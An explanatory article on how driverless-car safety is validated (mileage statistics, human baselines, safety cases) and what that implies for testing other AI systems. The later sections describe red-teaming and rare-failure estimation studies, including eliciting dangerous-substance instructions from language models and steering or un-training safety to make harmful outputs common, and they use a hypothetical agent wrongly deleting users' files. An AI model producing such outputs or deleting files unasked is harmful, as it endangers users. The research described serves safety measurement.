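# Automated vehicle validation as a model for demonstrating the safety of other AI systems

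## How driverless cars are shown to be safe, and why AI developers are interested

Automated vehicle validation means showing that a self-driving car is safe enough for public roads. For more than a decade, engineers, regulators and critics have counted miles and crashes, compared the results with human drivers, run simulations, and written up the safety argument for others to examine. Developers of other AI systems now face a similar problem, because they release models that millions of people use, the models sometimes fail, and nobody can check every situation in advance. Driving is one of the few fields where people have argued in public for years, and with real casualties, about what would count as proof that a machine-learning system is safe.

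### What an automated driving system does

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated conditions, with no human supervising, whereas driver assistance leaves a human in charge. The industry uses a scale from level 0 to level 5, set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) bases a system's level on the roles its designers gave the human user, the automation and the rest of the vehicle. At level 2, the car may steer, brake and accelerate, but the human watches the road the whole time. From level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is switched on.

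The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, uses slogans to explain the difference to car buyers: "You Drive, You Monitor" and "System Drives, You Ride". Neither fits level 3 very well, because the person at the wheel must be ready to take over on request. Robotaxis, the driverless taxis that companies such as Waymo operate, are level 4. They need no human driver, but they run only in limited service areas. People still help remotely, as Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who taught at Carnegie Mellon University, said of Waymo in Embedded's *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, a podcast interview from November 2025.

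A crash record for driver assistance reflects both the software and the person who corrects it, while one for an automated driving system reflects how the machine performs with nobody there to correct it. People using driver assistance are less reliable at correcting it than one might hope. Koopman told Embedded that a driver whose car has stopped at a thousand red lights is not ready when it fails to stop at the next one.

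A driverless car also has no driver to decide when not to drive. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare this with flying, where the pilot is supposed to keep the aircraft out of extreme weather. A driverless car has to enforce its own operating limits, so it must not start a trip in conditions outside them and needs an acceptably safe response when conditions change during the trip.

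### Five terms

Suppose a café manager wants to know whether a new waiter is careful. The waiter carries 2,000 trays in a month and drops four. The 2,000 trays are the exposure, the amount of use over which the manager counts failures. The failure rate is the number of failures of a defined kind divided by the exposure, here 4 in 2,000, or 1 in 500. The manager compares this with a baseline, perhaps the previous waiter's rate of 1 in 400. For a car, the exposure is usually miles, the failures are crashes of some stated severity, and the baseline is the crash rate of human drivers.

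Deciding which events to count is harder than doing the arithmetic. Robotaxis in San Francisco sometimes stopped where they were because they could not handle a situation safely. Stopping lowered the chance of a crash but got in the way of fire crews, and a count of crashes would miss that obstruction. The city's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, according to Koopman and Widen, who add that nobody had definitively shown that the interference harmed anyone.

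The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of stated conditions under which a developer designs and tests a system and a regulator permits it to operate. A ladder's label sets similar conditions, such as dry, level ground, one person at a time and a maximum load of 150 kilograms. For cars, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of draft United Nations rules, mentions geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

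A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For example, a teacher seeking permission for a swimming trip might claim that the class will be safe at a particular lake in June. The teacher would argue that every child can swim and that enough adults will be watching, with swimming certificates and a staff list as evidence. The same case would not justify a trip to the sea in March. This definition of a safety case predates driverless cars. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, adopted it from a British defence standard.

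### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence come up again and again in arguments about driverless cars.

- Road miles show how often the system fails in real traffic, if there are enough of them.
- A comparison with human drivers shows whether that failure rate is better or worse than the one people already live with.
- Simulation shows how the software responds to rare or dangerous situations that nobody would stage with real pedestrians, to the extent that the simulated world behaves like the real one.
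- Track tests show how the physical car, with its own sensors and brakes, copes with a situation that engineers can set up and repeat.
- A safety case shows how the separate pieces of evidence support the claim of safety, and which assumptions have nothing under them.
- A regulator's permit shows that somebody outside the company has accepted the system for use under stated conditions.

The number of miles needed to show that driverless cars are safe was already disputed when the fleets were small. In *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, Koopman (2023) told San Francisco's transportation authority that proof would take more than 100 million miles, at a time when each company had driven about 5 million in the city. Koopman compared the companies to runners asking for a medal after the first mile or so of a marathon. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*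 (2026) that it has since passed 200 million miles without a human driver and that its cars already make roads safer.

Testing of any kind can miss hazards that nobody wrote down, and more testing does not fix this. Koopman gives the example of a rental scooter that is required to brake when the rider has not paid. The software meets that requirement perfectly, but if nobody wrote down that the scooter must never brake hard at speed, nobody tests for that, and the rider can be thrown over the handlebars. Safety engineers therefore begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list what can go wrong, estimate how likely each hazard is and how much harm it would do, and then reduce the largest risks. James (2026), in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*, reports Koopman's complaint that many AI developers have never learned this discipline and believe "that testing gets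 you safety".

Regulators now ask for several kinds of evidence together. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials, show that their virtual test tools are credible, submit their safety management to audits, and keep reporting how the cars perform once they are in use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the forum built the rules around the safety case.

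The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human. The draft that Sidley examined set no numerical threshold for this, so a manufacturer has to argue that its car is good enough, and an authority has to judge the argument. Which authority does this, and when, still depends on the country. In the European Union, a regulator tests and approves a vehicle before anyone may sell it, while in the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

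### How developers test general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI is a model, such as a large language model, that people can use for many tasks its developer did not specify. The same model may draft a letter, explain a blood test and write a computer program. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier AI. An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. For example, it might read a customer's email, look up the order in a database and issue the refund. Jackson and Khan, writing for the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute, note that agents already have access to email, code repositories, databases and the open web. They consider it hard to evaluate even a model that only chats, and they see evaluating agents as a fundamentally different task. An evaluator can grade a chat answer after it is written, but an agent may already have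 done harm by then, such as deleting a file.

Before a release, developers of frontier models rely mostly on benchmarks, red-teaming and capability thresholds. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored as a percentage. In red-teaming, people or other models try to make the model do something harmful, so that the developer can fix weaknesses before others find them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that the developer defines in advance, such as being able to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. If tests suggest that a model has reached the threshold, the developer commits to strengthening safeguards or holding the model back.

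These tests measure different things from a crash rate. A benchmark gives a failure rate, but only for its own tasks, which may differ greatly from what users ask for. Red-teaming shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. A capability threshold concerns what the model could do if it were misused or went wrong by itself, not how often it fails. The failure rates also differ in scale. Koopman told Embedded that 99% is an excellent score for machine learning, but a life-critical function needs about six more nines, which means one failure in a hundred million instead of one in a hundred. Road miles have an advantage here, despite their cost, because a benchmark of a few thousand questions can't reliably distinguish a failure rate of one in a hundred million from a perfect record.

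The technology in driverless cars has become more like that of other AI systems. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo began with many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to notice that a light had turned green, and gradually shifted to fewer, larger foundation models. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, using single neural networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo also tried that approach and found that it was not safe enough. This shift makes the comparison closer for AI developers, because car companies also have to vouch for large networks whose workings they cannot fully inspect.

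### What three writers took from cars

Missy Cummings, an engineer who specialises in automation, joined NHTSA as senior safety adviser in late 2021 and set out five lessons in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2023. First, automation replaces drivers' errors with programmers' errors, which are harder to find. Second, AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. Cars from many manufacturers braked hard for no visible reason, and by May 2022 NHTSA had 758 complaints about this from owners of two Tesla models. Third, statistical guessing is a poor substitute for judgement when the situation is unclear. Fourth, models need upkeep because the world changes. A robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, ran into the back of an articulated bus after its software placed the rear of the bus where a normal bus's would be. Fifth, machines that are safe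 individually can still disrupt a city, as stalled robotaxis did when they blocked traffic.

Cummings concluded that companies should not police themselves. Instead, Cummings argued, agencies should define operating boundaries for systems that use AI, issue permits based on those boundaries, and hire people who understand the technology. Cummings rejected a ban or even a pause.

Parts of the argument are out of date. The claim that self-driving cars have about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions is based on the small fleets of 2023, and the assessment of language models is based on that year's models. The article also groups driver assistance with automated driving, so its count of at least 25 deaths linked to automotive AI is little help in judging cars without a driver. The lesson about upkeep has held up better, and it applies more strongly to a general-purpose model, because the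 developer may replace the model several times a year while the evidence from the previous version stays in the file.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same industry, arguing that real-world results should guide the rules, not speculative fears. Cummings would probably not object to using results, but the two disagree about how much use to allow before there are any, when evidence is thin. Permits for a limited area are one option, since they let a record build up while few people are at risk, but this approach works only if early failures are small enough to learn from.

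The journalist Timothy B. Lee called for more detail in *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry* (2024), subtitled "A productive safety debate needs to get specific." The article opens with a 2016 survey that asked whether a driverless car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle, given that its passenger is more likely to survive than the rider. Koopman and Widen collected incidents from actual use. One robotaxi struck a pedestrian, stopped, lost track of the person underneath and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the victim along. Others drove into wet concrete or trailed emergency tape down the street. None of the incidents involved a choice between victims. People who had prepared for the 2016 dilemma would have prepared for the wrong problem, which is some reason to distrust equally tidy thought experiments about other AI.

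Koopman has gone furthest in turning the experience with driverless cars into a method. The 2025 book *Embodied AI Safety* covers machine learning that acts on the physical world, in robotaxis, medical devices or household robots. Koopman argues that anyone who works on such systems should know the basics of safety engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and human-computer interaction, and that engineers should make a system satisfy several constraints at once instead of treating safety as a single total risk to reduce. Under this approach, a car that blocks a fire station is unacceptable even if its average safety record is good.

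Koopman says a driverless car is good enough if, case by case, it does what a careful and competent human driver would have done, though he calls this answer unsatisfying. For example, a car that breaks down in front of a firehouse driveway may stay there if its axle is broken, but should clear the driveway if it can roll another twenty feet. Koopman would use the same standard for liability, making the manufacturer liable for a machine's negligence as drivers are for their own.

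Most of this concerns machines that move, but Koopman also applies the first step, hazard analysis, to chatbots. Koopman advises prospective users to ask what the chatbot could get wrong, how much harm that would do, and whether the planned safeguard works, noting that a bored human reviewer is a weak safeguard. This is sensible advice for someone with one use in mind, but the analysis is harder for the chatbot's developer because it starts from a description of what the system is for, and a general-purpose model has no complete description of its uses. The standard of the careful human is also harder to apply. It is fairly clear what a competent driver does at a red light, but much less clear which human to compare with a model that answers medical, legal and personal questions for millions of people at once.

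The methods used to show that driverless cars are safe depend on several features of driving. The task stays the same from day to day, people agree that a crash is a failure, records show how often human drivers crash on the same streets, and most other road users are not trying to cause an accident. Other AI systems share anywhere from most of these features to almost none. Applying a method to another system therefore requires checking which features of driving made the method work and whether that system has them.

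## RAND's mileage calculation: how much failure-free use proves

Counting miles is the simplest way to test a driverless car. By early 2016, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes, none fatal. American traffic kills about one person per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would almost certainly have had no deaths over that distance either. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles it would take to tell whether driverless cars have a different death rate from human drivers.

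### The failure-free calculation

Suppose a car has a probability F of causing a death in any one mile. The probability that it drives that mile without causing a death is R = 1 − F, which engineers call the reliability. If every mile carries the same risk, and the outcome of one mile doesn't affect the others, the probability that it drives n miles without causing a death is Rⁿ.

Now suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and a sceptic maintains that its true death rate is still no better than the human one. If the sceptic is right, the chance of such a clean record is at most Rⁿ. Once Rⁿ has fallen to 5%, the sceptic has to believe in a one-in-twenty stroke of luck, and a statistician would claim 95% confidence that the rate is below the human one. The confidence C is therefore

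C = 1 − Rⁿ

and taking logarithms gives the number of miles:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013 the US fatality rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so R is 0.9999999891. The logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and the logarithm of R is −0.0000000109. Dividing the first by the second gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

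The rule of three simplifies this calculation. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − F) is close to −F when F is small, the required exposure at 95% confidence is about 3/F. Conversely, after n trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For example, a waiter who has carried 300 trays without dropping one has shown, at 95% confidence, a drop rate of at most 1 in 100.

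The 95% confidence level is a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% when it tests components. Using 50% would cut the requirement to about 64 million miles, while using 99% would raise it to about 422 million.

### When the cars do have fatal crashes

A real fleet will sooner or later have deaths, and then the task is to measure the rate. A count of random events typically varies by about its own square root. If the fleet has x deaths in n miles, the estimated rate is x/n, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96√x/n on either side. As a fraction of the estimate, that is 1.96/√x. To bring this fraction down to some chosen precision δ, the fleet needs

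x = (1.96/δ)² deaths, and so n = x/λ miles,

where λ is the true death rate. For a precision of 20% the first formula gives 96 deaths, and at the human rate it takes 8.8 billion miles to accumulate them. RAND's 100 cars would need 400 years. The safer the car, the longer this takes, because the deaths that make the measurement possible become rarer.

The third calculation concerns showing that the cars are better than people. Write H for the human rate and λ for the cars' true rate, which is lower. Then

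n = λ × ((1.645 + z) / (H − λ))²

The value 1.645 limits the risk of declaring the cars safer when they are not to 5%. The value of z depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars' true rate is 20% below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test needs 5 billion miles for 50% power (z = 0) and 11 billion miles for 80% power (z = 0.842). If the cars' rate is only 5% lower, 80% power requires 215 billion miles.

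Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need far fewer miles:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after a failure-free record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
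| Rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the journal version, reports the same results but adds that even more miles may be necessary because developers will keep changing the cars during years of testing. Both versions conclude that developers cannot simply "drive their way to safety" and will need other kinds of evidence.

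*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper published by SAE, objects that RAND's model and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo use the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which RAND calculated without the bell curve, and it barely affects the figures in billions, which assume at least 43 deaths. It does matter for a fleet with one death, where RAND's formula would put the upper limit at the equivalent of 2.6 deaths, while the exact calculation gives 4.7.

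### What the developer believed beforehand

RAND's arithmetic ignores everything the developer knew before the first mile. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, had already studied what prior knowledge adds, with aircraft in mind, where a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, treat probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises. An observer starts with a prior, a spread of belief over possible failure rates, which two numbers a and b describe. It is roughly as if the observer had already seen a failures in b hours. After a further t₀ hours without failure, the observer's probability that the system will survive another t hours is

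((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

For an observer who knows almost nothing, Littlewood and Strigini use a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible (a = 1, b = 0). The formula then becomes t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires observing a billion first.

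This result and RAND's 95% follow from the same prior, though this one looks much less reassuring. After 275 million miles without a death, an observer with a flat prior is 95% sure that the death rate is below the human one, but gives only even odds that the next 275 million miles will pass without a death. Both can hold because a rate just under the human one would still produce about three deaths over that distance.

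Littlewood and Strigini admit that a flat prior is unrealistic, so they also consider an observer who already has beliefs about the system. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts a thousand. With one possible prior, the observer gives the system a 46% chance before the test and 50% after it. The test added only four percentage points, so the rest had to come from confidence in the design and the way the team built it. They argue that such evidence rarely justifies so strong a belief about complex software.

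Strigini and colleagues later applied this reasoning to RAND's problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). When there are no failures to count, the answer depends heavily on the prior, but hardly anyone can defend a complete one. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets an engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. With no failures on record, that prior places the remaining 10% on a death rate barely above the human one, because an unsafe car with that rate is the hardest to rule out.

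Raising confidence from 90% to 95% means raising the odds that the car is good from 9:1 to 19:1. The clean record must therefore be about 2.1 times as likely for the good car as for the bad one, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence must raise the odds by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. Someone who starts at even odds needs roughly RAND's 275 million.

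A strong prior belief that the car is safe reduces the miles required only if nobody dies. In one example, Zhao and colleagues calculate the miles needed to support a claim that the fatality rate is 20% below the human rate, assuming 43 deaths occur. RAND's method requires 5 billion miles, while theirs, with 90% prior confidence, requires 79 billion. Once there are deaths, the least favourable reading of the assessor's belief is that it referred to an almost perfect car, and 43 deaths are overwhelming evidence against that. This stops a developer from using a confident prior to explain deaths away, though it may seem excessively cautious.

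### Strigini's defence, and Waymo's mileage

All these calculations assume that the car and the way people use it stay the same, so a mile driven with old software on an empty suburban road counts as much as a mile driven with new software downtown. In December 2025 Derek Jones, who writes about evidence-based software engineering, complained on a mailing list for safety engineers that RAND had made simplistic assumptions and put numbers into a basic formula. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, conceded that the assumption of no change is normally wrong but defended the calculation as a best case. If a claim fails even when every mile counts in full, it is certainly too optimistic, and Strigini still sees developers making such claims.

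Derek Jones also asked why RAND had imagined only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. In the same discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025) quotes Strigini's answer that RAND had asked whether to permit mass operation in the first place. Aviation regulators can see in retrospect that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but when they certify a new type, they have to judge whether it will be one of the rare exceptions. Jones is right that a large fleet makes the measurement feasible, but a developer can collect those miles only after someone has allowed the fleet onto the road.

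Waymo now has such a fleet. Its rider-only miles, driven with no human driver in the car, have reached about 271 million, 4 million short of RAND's minimum. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. What Waymo's mileage can prove depends on the number of deaths in the record:

| Deaths in 271 million miles | Upper 95% bound, deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.09 |
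|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

The bound is above the RAND benchmark of 1.09 in every row, so mileage alone cannot yet support a claim, at 95% confidence, that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate, even on the most favourable count. A fair count must include deaths in crashes that other drivers caused, because the national rate includes them. Under Zhao and colleagues' method, an assessor who began with 90% confidence in the engineering goal would accept a record without deaths, but one who began with 10% would not. After a single death, even the first assessor would need about 1.6 billion miles. For injuries, however, Waymo's 271 million miles is well above the 161 million that RAND's table gives for detecting a 20% improvement, and Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers cover injuries.

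### Three million agent tasks

The formula isn't specific to cars, so a developer can use it for an AI agent. Suppose the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent deletes a file the user wanted to keep in at most one task in a million. Then n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999999) = 2,995,731, so the agent has to complete about three million tasks without wrongly deleting a file. If it wrongly deletes one, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million tasks.

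At ten million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million still means ten wrongly deleted files a day on average, or 3,650 a year. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same rate to a million queries a day, which gives an average of one harmful output a day. In a footnote, they confuse this average with the probability of at least one harmful output on a given day, which is about 63%.

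Developers can test an agent much faster than a car because they can run thousands of copies at once, so three million tasks need not take years. Recognising failures is harder, though. A fatal crash is obvious, but a person or program must check what an agent did. At one minute per task, three million checks take 50,000 hours. An automatic checker requires less labour, but if it catches only half the failures, three million tasks with no detected failures show only that the failure rate is below two in a million. The test tasks must also resemble what users ask for, so developers need real usage data. Copies of one model can also fail together, so their tasks are not fully independent trials.

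Published tests are often much smaller than this. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation that found no instance of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini model. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

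A count of fatal crashes records only the crashes that happened, but a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a tester can sometimes measure how likely a bad answer was even if the model didn't give it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities from a small sample of queries to predict the worst case among many more.

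They estimate, for each test query, the probability p that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score decreases roughly linearly with that score. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, predicts this pattern under certain conditions. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The line is log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries scoring above ψ, so one query in n will score above −(log n + b)/a.

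In most of the tests, Jones and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of sample sizes, it was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time, and low forecasts are the dangerous ones. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

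A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a safety claim, but the choice of queries is a more serious limit. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the simulated deployment queries from the same source, and never forecast across more than three orders of magnitude. Real users change their behaviour, and some adapt their requests to the model's weaknesses. The line is also fitted to only ten scores, so the result depends on which queries were in the sample.

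A follow-up paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic by forecasting the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The paper separates the error into random noise, curvature in a relationship that should be linear, and the effect of rare kinds of input missing from the sample. More mathematics cannot fix the last of these, because common prompts may contain no information about how the model will respond to a rare one.

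Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead, training it so that its worst scores fall closer to the line. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 without making the worst cases riskier. On the toxic prompts, the typical reduction was a factor of about three. This approach to safety engineering is unusual, but it roughly parallels Littlewood and Strigini's older advice to keep designs simple, partly so that others could verify them.

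Other researchers estimate how often rare failures occur by first making them more common. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When they sampled one answer per request, the model answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Sampling that many answers takes a lot of compute, so they altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk from similar prompts.

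Reichherzer and colleagues run a model's safety training in reverse until the failure becomes frequent, measure its rate, and extrapolate back to the original model. With about 1,000 labelled runs, they estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and sample more from partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure. These methods can replace much brute-force testing, but the tester has to name the failure in advance and choose the prompts. The resulting estimate covers only that failure on those prompts, whereas RAND's count of deaths includes every fatal cause, even ones nobody thought of.

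### What an update does to the count

Each count so far applies to only one version of a system. Chambers takes the strictest view, arguing that changing one line of code or one neural network parameter invalidates any safety claim based on earlier operating hours. Chambers cites a single faulty firewall rule that caused a worldwide outage at the internet company Cloudflare in July 2019. Littlewood and Strigini had made a similar point about repairs, arguing that a bad fix can do unlimited damage. They saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

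If most changes are small, however, throwing away the whole record after each one seems wasteful. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of it a developer may keep. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million failure-free miles that a strong prior requires. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor now relies on a weak belief about how the versions compare instead of a strong belief about the engineering goal.

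The same proportions hold for the agent that must not delete files. With the equivalent strong prior, the first version would need about 750,000 failure-free tasks. An update would need about 210,000 more if the developer began 99% confident that it was no worse than the first version, and nearly 1.9 million more if only 80% confident. A developer would probably find it hard to justify 99% confidence after retraining a large network, since retraining can alter behaviour unrelated to the intended change.

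Frequent updates also limit what use after release can prove, because each version can build a record only until it is replaced. If an agent handles a million tasks a day for 90 days without an update or a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below one in 30 million. That is more than enough to support the file-deletion claim. To support a claim of one in a billion at the same volume, the developer would have to leave the model unchanged for more than eight years.

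## Waymo's 271 million miles: choosing the human baseline

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo can count its own miles and crashes but has to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had, and most of the dispute about its results concerns that estimate.

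### Three serious crashes

Waymo publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, so a reader can calculate the crash counts. The cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, Waymo's term for its human baseline, which is a 94.82% reduction. The benchmark was therefore 55/0.9482 ≈ 58 crashes, and the cars had 3. The same calculation gives the counts in the other rows.

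| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Benchmark, per million miles | Crashes expected | Crashes observed | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |

A fleet that has three serious crashes may have been lucky or unlucky. The 95% confidence interval for its true average over this distance runs from 0.62 to 8.8 crashes. A fleet averaging 8.8 would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and one averaging 0.62 would have three or more equally rarely. Dividing both averages by the human figure of 58 puts Waymo's rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%. Chance variation in the human record hardly matters, because people drove billions of miles in these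 cities.

With so few crashes, the size of the reduction is uncertain, but there clearly was one. The fleet would have needed 44 serious crashes for the interval to reach 58. An error in the benchmark is a bigger concern than chance, but the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high before chance could explain the apparent improvement.

The count of three serious crashes may also be incomplete. Through March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, a 94% reduction, which also implies three. The fleet then drove another 51 million miles, over which the benchmark predicts about eight more serious crashes, but the count didn't rise. Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" rather than serious until a police report confirms the injury, so recent crashes may still be missing. Waymo does not compare deaths separately because the fleet has still driven too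 few miles, as RAND's arithmetic implies.

### From police records to a benchmark

To build the human baseline, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and shows how easily a mismatch between the two sides of the comparison can bias the result.

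One such mismatch is in the unit being counted. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Waymo's record counts vehicles, so the human figure must count them too. In 2022, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States involved 10.5 million vehicles. Counting crashes gives 1.9 per million miles, while counting crashed vehicles gives 3.3. Comparing Waymo with the lower figure would make its cars look almost twice as bad, relative to human drivers, as they are.

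The benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than surface streets, so leaving them out raises the benchmark and makes Waymo's reduction larger. The choice of city has a bigger effect. Waymo's injury-crash rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, at 0.67 per million miles against 0.56. But the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo's reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix.

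The Waymo and human data must also use the same definition of a crash. For most of this period, companies had to report almost any contact that caused damage to NHTSA, whereas police records leave out most small scrapes. In 41% of the vehicle collisions Waymo reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Waymo therefore compares injuries and airbag deployments, which are recorded fairly well in both datasets. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police records do not count such vehicles either. These exclusions lower Waymo's count, which is fair because they match the human data, but they can hide a crash that a robotaxi provoked without being hit.

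NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ from city to city. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so if police records miss any of those, its figures for them understate the improvement.

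For minor-damage crashes, most of the benchmark would come from the correction for unreported crashes. Scanlon and colleagues used two estimates of the share of damage-only crashes that never reach the police, 60% and 84%. The lower estimate multiplies the police count by 2.5 and the higher one by 6.25. A company that based its headline claim on minor crashes could more than double its benchmark by choosing the higher estimate.

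The last adjustment accounts for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and six in its centre. If they do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs, their average is three. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of five. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues applied this kind of reweighting to more than 20 million miles of Waymo's driving in *Dynamic Benchmarks*. Depending on crash severity, it raised the benchmark by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in the Phoenix area. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase.

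Reweighting usually helps Waymo, because robotaxis go where passengers are, and those streets tend to have more crashes. It would hurt a company that kept its cars in quiet suburbs. Waymo's published figures don't adjust for the time of day, because official mileage estimates are annual averages. When Chen and colleagues made this adjustment in San Francisco, the benchmark changed by between −2% and +16%.

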